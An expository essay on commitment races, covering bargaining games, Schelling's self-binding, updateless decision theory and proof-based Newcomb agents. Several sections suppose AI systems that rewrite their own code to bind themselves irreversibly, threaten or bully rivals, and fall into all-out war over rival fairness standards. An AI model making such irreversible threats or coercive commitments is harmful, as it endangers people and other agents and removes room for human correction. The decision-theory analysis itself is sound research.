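# Commitment races between agents: what committing first costs in knowledge, and how commitments relate to what an agent is

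## Games, commitments and updateless choice

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, though all would do better if all waited. A commitment here is a fact about an agent that fixes how it will act, or how its action will depend on what it learns, and that the agent will not later undo. A large bet with a third party, a stubborn character or a program's source code can be such a fact. The subject draws on two literatures that developed separately. Economists studying bargaining have asked since the 1950s how a negotiator can profit from having fewer choices. Since 2009, writers on the web forum LessWrong have developed a branch of decision theory about agents whose choices others can predict.

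### Four games

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. The first number in each pair below is the payoff to the driver whose move is on the left.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Go straight | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Going straight is better if the other driver swerves (a payoff of 5 instead of 3), and swerving is better if the other driver goes straight (1 instead of −10). If the other driver goes straight with probability p, the expected payoff is 3 − 2p for swerving and 5 − 15p for going straight, so swerving is better when p is above 2/13, or about 15 percent. A driver who can raise the opponent's estimate of p above 2/13 wins, because the opponent will then swerve.

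In the split-10 demand game, two players each write a number without seeing the other's. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number it wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A player who is sure the other wrote 7 does best to write 3. The pairs 5 and 5, 7 and 3, and 9 and 1 are therefore all stable, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own number.

In the ultimatum game, two players also divide 10 in whole numbers, but they move in turn. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own payoff, and decides after hearing the offer, will accept 1 rather than get 0. A proposer that foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9.

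In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with two bank robbers whom the prosecutor can convict only of a firearms offence, which carries two years. Each can give evidence that convicts the other of armed robbery, which takes a year off the informer's sentence and adds ten to the other's. If both stay silent, each serves 2 years; if both talk, each serves 11; if only one talks, the talker serves 1 year and the silent one 12. In the one-shot version, they play only once, so neither can punish a betrayal in a later round.

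Talking saves a robber a year whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint silence to joint talking. Andreou points out that news of the other's choice is therefore of no use to a player deciding what to do. An unconditional commitment to silence gains a robber nothing, because the other will talk anyway. A conditional commitment can help. When one robber has visibly committed to stay silent if and only if the other does, the other faces 2 years for silence and 11 for talking. Superrational players assume that others who reason the same way will make the same choice, so they compare those two outcomes without any commitment.

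### Giving up an option

The demand game has too many stable outcomes for reasoning alone to pick one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, found the same problem in haggling over a price. At any price both sides would accept, at least one side would retreat further to save the deal, and both sides know it. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, and the essay's central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory.

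In the main example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller would accept $16,000 if pressed, and each knows the other's figure. The buyer can announce that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to it, so $16,000 really is the limit. The buyer gains by making one of its own options worse, because the seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

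The bet works only if the seller knows about it. A seller who doesn't will hold out for $19,000, and the buyer will have to walk away from a sale they both wanted. The bet must also be hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, which would restart the bargaining among all three.

The same logic applies to the other games. In Chicken, a driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible gets 5 and leaves the opponent with 1, provided the opponent realises the driver can't stop. In the ultimatum game, a responder that has visibly bound itself to refuse anything below 5 will be offered 5, even though refusing 4 would hurt the responder too and it would not want to refuse when the time came. Schelling saw this as typical of a certain kind of threat, in which the threatener wants to be bound to an act it does not want to perform,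 and is less likely to have to perform it the more certain it is to do so if defied.

Schelling imagined a culture in which both sides can commit, because everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the parties talk face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins, so each has a reason to hurry. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale, just as when both players in the demand game have bound themselves to 7. Being unable to receive messages can help a party bargaining by letter, because it cannot learn of the other's commitment and be deterred by it, but this advantage depends on the other side knowing that the party is out of reach.

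### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Schelling's bargainers mostly need a device to bind them to their commitments, such as a bet, a representative with fixed instructions, or a reputation at stake. If a predictor can see how an agent will choose, the agent doesn't need such a device, but deciding what to choose becomes much harder.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor put the million there only if it predicted that the agent would take the opaque box alone.

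Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that will cause the best results. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent, which is barely better than chance.

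*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes another way to judge the choice, which is to ask what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point. In Newcomb's problem, it would have wanted to commit to taking one box. Even a causal reasoner would agree if it could commit before the prediction, since the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The paper adds that, for causal decision theory, the answer depends on which earlier point one picks and on how the predictor works. A commitment made after the predictor has finished cannot cause it to fill the box.

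Newcomb's problem leaves it unclear whether the dispute is about causes or timing. *Counterfactual Mugging*, published in 2009 by LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov, presents a case that separates the two. A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

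Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay. The evidential reasoner already knows how the coin fell, so it would learn from paying only that it is $100 poorer. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them before the toss. At that point the arrangement had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Nesov mentions that an agent with advance warning could have arranged to lose $1,000 to a third party unless it paid Omega, which is the same trick the house buyer used. Omega gives no warning, so only the agent's way of making decisions can make it pay.

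An agent might be choosing an act or a policy. An act is what it does now, given everything it knows, and keeping the $100 is plainly the better act. A policy is a rule for what to do given each thing the agent might observe or work out. To compare policies, the agent needs a prior, the probabilities it holds before it takes in the information in question. Here the prior is one half for heads and one half for tails, so "pay if asked" beats "refuse if asked" by $4,950 on average. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior and follows it whatever it later learns.

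Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, five months after Nesov's post, according to the dates in *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each result of the coin toss. An agent that pays ends with nothing in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both. The agent is "updateless" only in that it still gives each run a weight of one half after seeing how the coin fell. It can still act on the result.

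Dai's first version still looked for the best output for the one input it had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the difference between that version and Dai's correction of it, UDT1.1. The corrected agent considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. It finds the best mapping before it looks at any input, and then simply reads off what that mapping prescribes. The change matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of a program receive the inputs 1 and 2 and win only if their outputs differ. Each copy, looking for the best output for its own input, may find nothing to choose between A and B. A whole mapping, such as "A on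 1, B on 2", settles the matter for both.

Even without a superhuman predictor, the best policy can require an act that is worse for the agent in the situation at hand. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better policy, even though it costs her 25 cents when she has a low card and could lose nothing by showing it.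 It works because Bob reasons well about Alice, much as the house buyer's bet works because the seller knows of it.

Edward McClennen's older term "resolute choice" means sticking to a plan one has made but would now prefer to drop. Philosophers dispute whether this is rational. Andreou concludes that, if it is, paying for a device to bind oneself may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the same benefit. Updateless choice requires somewhat more than resolute choice, because the agent facing Omega has to keep to a plan it never had the chance to make.

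The best policy then depends heavily on the prior. In a reply to Nesov's post, one reader imagined a rival named No-mega, which pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If q is the chance of meeting No-mega and not Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q is below about a third. An agent will also prefer to refuse if its prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Demski and Garrabrant also object that the theory makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas real agents think of new possibilities as they go.

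### Uncertainty about what one could compute

An agent can learn by calculating as well as by observing. Before it calculates, it has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet worked out. Standard probability theory cannot represent this. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Arithmetic determines whether the claim is true, so a reasoner whose probabilities respect logic must assign it a probability of either 1 or 0, even if it has no idea which.

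*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents a better approach, an algorithm that treats its probabilities as prices in a market. It sets the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

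Uncertainty of this kind can replace the coin. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov has Omega announce that the 10,000th digit of pi is 8, and ask for $100 because the digit is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent willing to pay on even. Nesov thought this case was essentially the same as the original, but Dai had doubts. If Omega works out what the agent would do if told that the digit is odd or even, the answer is definite, because Omega can run the agent's program on that message. But if Omega works out what the agent would do if the digit itself were different, Dai saw no objective answer, because the result would depend on how Omega chose to alter the agent's code.

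There is nonetheless an argument that an agent should treat such cases like coin tosses. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supposes that an AI must write a successor program to face Omega in its place. The AI cannot compute the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. Making the successor pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Given what the AI knows, this is a very good bet, so it writes a successor that pays. To be consistent with that choice when it faces Omega itself, the AI must also keep using the probabilities it had before it did the arithmetic, and pay even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Such an agent is logically updateless, meaning that it is updateless about the results of computation as well as about observations.

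## What a commitment race is and why it goes wrong

An agent that fixes its policy early has to decide how it will respond to results it has not yet worked out. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that certain agents will rush to do this even though they would all do better by thinking for longer. Kokotajlo worries about artificial general intelligence, meaning software able to do most kinds of intellectual work, because such a system could bind itself simply by changing its own code. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify far more thought than the problem has had, but does not say that disaster is likely.

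### Why each agent hurries

The argument is about best-responders, agents that do whatever is best for them given what they have learned others will do. Kokotajlo calls them "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than usual, because they don't care how their options came about. If a rival's threat has spoiled the good options, a best-responder picks the least bad of the rest. The post calls such agents cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating.

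A best-responder yields to a commitment once it learns of it, just as Schelling's house seller takes $16,000 once the buyer has made the bet. So a commitment is valuable to whoever makes it, provided the other side learns of it while it can still adapt. If both sides are best-responders, each wants the other to learn of its commitment, and each wants to avoid learning of the other's first, because its best response would then be to yield. Both motives favour committing early. But an agent that commits early knows less than it could have, because it has had little time to study the other side or work out which commitments are sensible. And two agents that commit without knowing of each other's commitments may bind themselves to things that cannot both happen.

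Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues that a sensible agent would not yield, because it could refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Kokotajlo accepts that the argument does not apply to such an agent, but is not confident that every powerful AI system will behave this way. The standard theories of rational choice recommend best-responding, and a developer might build a system on them.

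Even a capable agent may commit too early to foresee the clash and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo argues that the agent will weigh the value of further thought, but that the strategic gain from being early will push it to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. The post compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or letting it grow. Both gain by letting it grow, but each wants to grab it one turn before the other does, and this reasoning carries back to the first turn. Conditional commitments ("I will retaliate unless...") do not remove the pressure, because the agent still has to choose its exceptions while it knows little.

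### Before and after without a clock

"First" in this argument refers to logical time rather than clock time. One piece of reasoning comes before another in logical time if the second depends on the result of the first. *Logical Time* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who thinks about moving a bishop, plays the game out mentally, loses, and so moves something else. The real game depends on how the imagined one went, so it comes later in logical time.

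Demski's other example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay once they reach town. Here the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who judges the hitchhiker's honesty by looking at them. In ordinary time, the payment comes after the judgement. But both depend on a general fact about how people's faces relate to their behaviour, which Ekman has learned by observing other people and which comes much earlier in logical time.

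The order of two agents in logical time can be the reverse of their order in calendar time. Suppose someone in 2040 writes a very short program that always goes straight in Chicken. Another agent, running since 2030, has already worked out what programs of that sort do. The older agent's choice depends on a result about the newer one, so the older agent is later in logical time. If the older agent is a best-responder, it will swerve.

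An agent that wants to predict another is trying to be later than it, and two agents that try to predict each other compete to be later. Demski points out that in Chicken, an agent in a sense wants to be earlier, so that the other driver responds to it. However, being early limits what an agent can know. An early agent can often forecast a later one quite well by studying similar agents in similar situations, but any method short of running the later agent's whole computation could be wrong.

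Traditional game theory leaves out this competition to commit first. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so each is in effect later than the other, and Demski leaves open whether such loops make sense. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and discourages attempts to define it formally. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't need a single order covering all agents. In it, each agent learns about the others on its own subjective timeline and yields to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. Two agents can then both be "first" if each commits before learning about the other, in which case they crash.

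### The race in numbers

Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, can model a small race. Each driver independently either commits to going straight or waits. A driver who waits sees what the other has done, and swerves if the other has committed. Suppose that if both wait, they talk and agree to swerve.

Waiting then has the same payoffs as swerving did before, and committing has the same payoffs as going straight, so the break-even probability is again 2/13. It is not an equilibrium for both drivers always to wait, since each would gain by committing, or for both always to commit. In the only equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each commits with probability 2/13 and gets an average of about 2.69, instead of the 3 it would get if both always waited. They both wait in about 71.6 percent of games, only one commits in 26 percent, and they crash in about 2.4 percent. When only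 one commits, the payoffs of 5 and 1 add up to 6, the same total as when both wait, so the entire loss comes from the crashes.

There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always commits and the other always waits. Nobody crashes in these, so the drivers could avoid the danger if they already agreed on who had priority.

The loss of 0.31 is small, but it assumes that each driver correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit. Under that assumption, the loss shrinks further as crashes get worse. If a crash gives each driver −100 instead of −10, the equilibrium probability of committing falls to 2/103, and they crash about once in 2,650 games. Wrong estimates can make crashes much more likely. With the original payoff of −10, a driver does best to commit whenever it puts the chance that the other will commit below 2/13. If both drivers put it at 10 percent, each expects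 3.5 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and crash. Drivers that commit early are especially likely to make this mistake, because they have had little chance to learn how the other thinks.

### Two standards of fairness

Agents can also clash when neither is trying to exploit the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

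Both solutions are formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement. Suppose the two systems have 10 units of a resource to divide. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, but the second system has no use for more than 6. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. If u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs, the possible agreements are those with u₁ + u₂ at most 10 and u₂ at most 6.

The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product u₁ × u₂. Here it is (5, 5), with a product of 25. The second system's limit of 6 makes no difference, because the best point lies below it.

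The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The first system could have got at most 10 and the second at most 6. If each gets a fraction k of its maximum, then 10k + 6k = 10, so k is 0.625 and the payoffs are (6.25, 3.75).

Each side can give a principled reason for the formula that favours it. The second system can argue that the limit of 6 is irrelevant, since nobody proposed to give it more than that. The first can argue that it stood to gain more from a deal and that an equal sacrifice should reflect this. If the first insists on 6.25 and the second on 5, their demands total 11.25 units when only 10 are available, so both get nothing, even before either carries out its punishment. Either formula alone would have divided all 10 units, and the two formulas differ by only 1.25 units in what they give each side.

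More thought about fairness might not have led the two systems to the same formula. But if they had learned of their disagreement before committing, they could at least have compared what they would lose by giving way with what they would lose in a war.

### What economists had proved

Economists had been studying incompatible commitments for decades. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes an early formal model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Two bargainers make demands, and if the demands are incompatible, each can back down at a cost that only it knows. Crawford showed that such bargaining can break down, and that every equilibrium includes some chance of a breakdown if a high cost of backing down is unlikely. This is because an aggressive demand is a good gamble when the other side can probably back down at low cost. Sometimes both sides take that gamble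 and both turn out to have high costs, so neither backs down.

Uncertainty about what each side would lose by backing down matters a great deal. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) note in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that in later models, the two sides reach an efficient agreement when both know these losses exactly. Commitments then typically affect only who gets what.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a harsher result in 2008 for commitments that cost a little to make and cannot be undone. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates their argument, which eliminates every strategy that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does. Suppose two players have 10 to divide. Each either commits to a demand or stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 5 each. If only one commits, it gets what it demanded and the other gets the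 rest. If both commit and their demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing.

Committing to 5 or less is pointless, because a flexible player always gets at least as much and avoids the cost of committing. Each player therefore knows that the other will either stay flexible or demand more than 5. A demand for 7 brings in 7 against a flexible opponent and nothing against a committed one. The player could instead demand all 10 with probability 0.7 and stay flexible with probability 0.3. Against a flexible opponent, this brings in 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average. It is also better against a committed opponent, because the player makes a useless commitment, and incurs its cost, less often. The same reasoning rules out every demand between 5 and 10, so each player will either demand all 10 or stay flexible.

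Three outcomes remain possible. Either player may take everything while the other stays flexible, or both may choose at random whether to commit. If committing reduces a player's payoff by 0.1, players who choose at random each commit 98 percent of the time, so they end in conflict in about 96 percent of cases. On average each gets 0.1, equal to that reduction. A smaller reduction makes this outcome worse, because players then commit more often.

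Ellingsen and Miettinen also considered attempts to commit that succeed with probability q below 1. Only one outcome then remains, in which both players try to commit. Conflict follows if both succeed, which has probability q², or 81 percent if q is 0.9. Trying is worthwhile even against a rival that is certain to try, because the rival's attempt may fail.

Conflict is far more common in this model than in Chicken, where the rate is 2.4 percent, because the players have so little to lose from it. A driver that swerves gets 1 instead of the −10 it would get in a crash. A bargainer that yields to a demand for everything gets nothing, and if it commits as well, it gets nothing and pays a small fee.

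Real bargainers do much better than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. The proposer made an offer, and if it failed, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both first chose a binding minimum at the same time. The theory predicts that, if both are self-interested, the responder will commit to 10 euros and the proposer won't commit at all. Instead, both tended to commit to about half. In later rounds they wasted almost none of the money, while pairs who could not commit in advance still lost some to refused offers. Half is an obvious standard for dividing money, and people who share a standard can commit simultaneously without clashing. The experiment did not test what happens when two plausible standards conflict, as they do in Kokotajlo's example.

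*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the analysis to larger groups whose members can vow to reject any offer below a chosen threshold. It finds that there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains when a deal needs everyone's consent, but none when a majority is enough. A majority can go ahead without a member that holds out for too much, but when only two agents are bargaining, neither can be left out.

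### Refusing to look

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that the other side can refuse to look at a commitment. A blindfolded driver will not notice that the opponent has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

Economists have a formal version of this objection. Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. *The Fragility of Commitment* found that a small cost of looking has the same effect in many standard games. A follower who is certain that the leader will commit to some action will not pay even a cent to check. The leader can then do something more profitable unnoticed, and the follower, knowing this, has no reason to expect the commitment.

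Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) reply in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* with an example of two firms that choose how much to produce. The first number in each pair is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower produces a medium amount | Follower produces a small amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a medium amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

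If both firms know that the follower cannot see the leader's choice, the leader does best by producing a medium amount, whatever it expects the follower to do, and both get 6. If both know that the follower can see it, the leader produces a large amount. The follower's best response is to produce a small amount, so the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2. Being able to see the leader's choice apparently leaves the follower 4 worse off.

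Now suppose that the leader is unsure whether the follower can see how much it produces. If the leader puts the chance at two thirds or less, there is an equilibrium in which it produces a medium amount and both get 6. If it puts the chance at three quarters or more, it produces a large amount, and the follower gets 2 even when it cannot see, because it correctly guesses this. The follower is harmed by the leader's belief that it can see, not by actually being able to see.

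A blindfold therefore protects an agent only if the rival learns of it before committing, so wearing one is a commitment like any other. Kokotajlo made much the same reply to the reader. The rival can still study an agent that refuses to look. That agent has committed to acting on its priors, in the hope that the rival will notice and adapt. If both drivers wear blindfolds, each wrongly expecting the other to look, they can still crash.

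Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also argue that the fragility results unrealistically assume the follower is certain what the leader will do. Suppose instead that the follower thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a large amount. It can expect at most 5.5 without looking and 5.6 if it looks, so it would pay up to 0.1 to look, and the leader can gain by committing. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value once players are less than fully rational. Agents in a commitment race know little about one another, so they are far from the certainty that the fragility results require.

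*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes the most ambitious use of committing before learning about rivals. It argues that there is no real time pressure, because an agent that learns of distant rivals only by simulating them can think for as long as it likes, make its commitment, and then start simulating. Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. The agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to any rival that committed without knowing about the exception. It seems to lose nothing by doing so, because such a rival cannot be responding to the exception. But if agents do add the exception, rivals that commit blindly will win, which restarts the race. The author also came to doubt that an agent could work out what to commit to without imagining its rivals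 accurately enough to be swayed by their threats.

### Flexibility, power and reputation

Another reader pointed out that an agent gives up future options when it commits, and that a best-responder can take this loss into account. An agent that can truly bind itself might therefore be very reluctant to do so. Kokotajlo agreed that agents have to strike a balance, but replied that in a race each one commits too early.

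Both points hold in the Chicken model. If the flexibility lost by committing lowers a driver's payoff by 1, the equilibrium probability of committing falls from 2/13 to 1/13. The drivers then crash in about 0.6 percent of games, and each gets about 2.85 on average, more than without the loss. The race stops altogether only when the loss reaches 2, which is what a driver gains by committing against one that waits. Lost flexibility therefore makes drivers less likely to commit, but it stops the race only when they have little to gain by committing.

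The same reader thought that the better-informed agent would usually do better because it could choose its commitments more wisely. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that an ignorant agent may commit to a plan that benefits itself, with war as the alternative. A better-informed best-responder will then go along with the plan because it knows about the commitment.

Another objection, raised by a reader, is that raw power matters more than skill at bargaining. The target of a threat will give up no more than it is worth to them to avoid the harm. An agent strong enough to do great harm can probably get most of what it wants by itself, and a weak one cannot extract much however cleverly it commits. Kokotajlo granted that on Earth a single system might become so dominant that bargaining hardly mattered. But agents of comparable strength would still have a reason to commit early. The reader also made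 an important exception for acausal trade, in which agents that can never interact adjust their behaviour to their predictions of one another, because an agent cannot take what it wants from a partner it will never meet. The reader doubted that such trade was real, while Kokotajlo thinks commitment races will be an especially serious problem if it is.

Reputation is the most familiar protection against threats. Even a best-responder will not give a school bully its lunch money if it expects that to invite more bullying, and Kokotajlo accepts that this is reason enough to refuse in most ordinary situations. Reputation may offer less protection among AI systems. They could threaten harm greater than any that would later follow from giving in, some might be hard to retaliate against, and some might not believe that other powerful agents are watching for signs of weakness. People also resort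 to brutal threats and destructive fights where no authority restrains them.

Pei shows how precedent can support moderate demands. When the default division is fixed in advance, players who bargain repeatedly behave as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, and any commitment they make is to demand everything. Pei then lets each agreement become the default for the next round, so a player who gives in starts that round in a worse position. If the players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every round.

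Pei proves that such equilibria exist, and the same game also has wasteful ones. This is an instance of the folk theorem, the general result that almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable when players meet repeatedly. Kokotajlo concludes that repetition does not end the race. A player that commits first to punishing every departure from its favourite arrangement can still impose that arrangement on a best-responder.

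Agents that meet only once might also have something like a reputation. Demski suggests that an agent can treat simpler versions of its situation as earlier rounds, including the same game between players that have thought for less time. It could then cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma by copying what the other player did in those rounds. But the folk theorem also applies to these imagined rounds, so the players can settle into mutual punishment.

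## How more computing power can lose: the agent that simulates its predictor

In a commitment race, each agent would rather not be the first to learn what the other has committed to. A powerful agent may find it hard to avoid learning this, because it can calculate what a weaker agent will do. In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who writes on decision theory, described a version of Newcomb's problem in which this ability costs the agent $999,000. The problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor".

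### Drescher's problem

Drescher's predictor reasons from the agent's decision theory and how much computing power the agent has, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent follows updateless decision theory and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor's entire reasoning.

The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it put in the opaque box. The agent stays certain of the contents whether it supposes it will take one box or two. So it takes both for the extra $1,000, as a causal reasoner would.

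The predictor cannot run the agent, but it can follow this argument in outline. The agent will calculate the prediction, treat it as settled, and take both boxes whatever the prediction is. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The prediction was correct, and so was the agent's simulation of it. An agent with a simple rule of always taking one box would have got $1,000,000, because the predictor could recognise that rule.

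Wei Dai described a similar failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2009. Two agents reason alike, but one has enough computing power to simulate the other. While the stronger agent is unsure what the weaker one will do, it can expect their choices to match and so stay silent. Once it has computed the weaker agent's choice, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the weaker agent will do, so it talks. The weaker agent foresees this and talks too. With the prison terms given earlier, each serves 11 years instead of 2.

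### The same problem as a search for proofs

Some readers suspected that Drescher's puzzle contradicts itself, because the predictor takes the agent's choice into account while the agent treats the prediction as fixed. One way to check is to write both sides as programs, which Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, did in 2011 with programs that search for mathematical proofs. Patrick LaVictoire later wrote up a model with two versions, one in which the agent succeeds and one in which it fails.

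The agent in the model uses "proof-based UDT", a procedure described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it searches for a proof that one of its actions would lead to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In Newcomb's problem, it looks first for a way to get $1,001,000 (the contents of both boxes when the opaque one is full), then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If it finds no proof, LaVictoire's agent takes both boxes.

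The two sides reason from different axioms. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC is a much stronger system of axioms about sets, which most mathematicians accept as a foundation for mathematics. ZFC proves everything that PA proves about numbers, and also that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. PA cannot even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions.

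In each version, one side has the stronger axioms and the other can search further.

| | Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, proofs of any length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to length N | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Both results depend on a lemma. Let A be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within a certain number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

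A outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that A outputs 1.

If A outputs 1, PA can prove it by tracing A's run step by step. Conversely, if PA proves that A outputs 1, then A does output 1, because PA is sound, which ZFC can prove.

In the version where the agent reasons in ZFC, the predictor searches through the proofs of PA until it finds one that the agent takes one box or one that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second. The agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. If it takes one box, the lemma implies that PA proves that it does, and because the predictor has no limit on its search, it will find the proof and fill the box.

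The agent acts on this proof only if it has not already found one for $1,001,000. If it had found a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, it would have taken both, the predictor would have found that out, and the payoff would have been $1,000. ZFC would then have proved something that a finite calculation refutes, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same argument rules out a proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, or that taking both leads to $1,000,000. So the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

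This argument also rules out a familiar problem. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so an agent that could prove it will not take one box could also prove that taking one box would bring any payoff at all. But the agent would act on such a proof and take one box, which contradicts what it had just proved.

With the two systems swapped, the agent reasons in PA and the predictor in ZFC. The agent can search all PA proofs, which requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The predictor gives up after proofs of length N, so the agent can run the predictor's search to the end.

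If the predictor fills the opaque box, PA proves that the box is full, because the agent can trace the predictor's run. PA therefore proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, which is the first payoff on the agent's list, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,000 and does not prove any higher payoff, so the agent again takes both. A short proof in ZFC can therefore show that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds such a proof and leaves the box empty.

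The agent can no longer infer "the predictor will find a proof that I take one box" from "I take one box". That inference worked when the predictor could search for long enough to retrace everything the agent did. Here the agent's run is too long to retrace, so PA does not prove that step. PA instead proves that the box is empty, and hence that taking one box leads to $0. A program with the single instruction "take one box" would have got $1,000,000 from this same predictor, because ZFC has a very short proof of what that program does.

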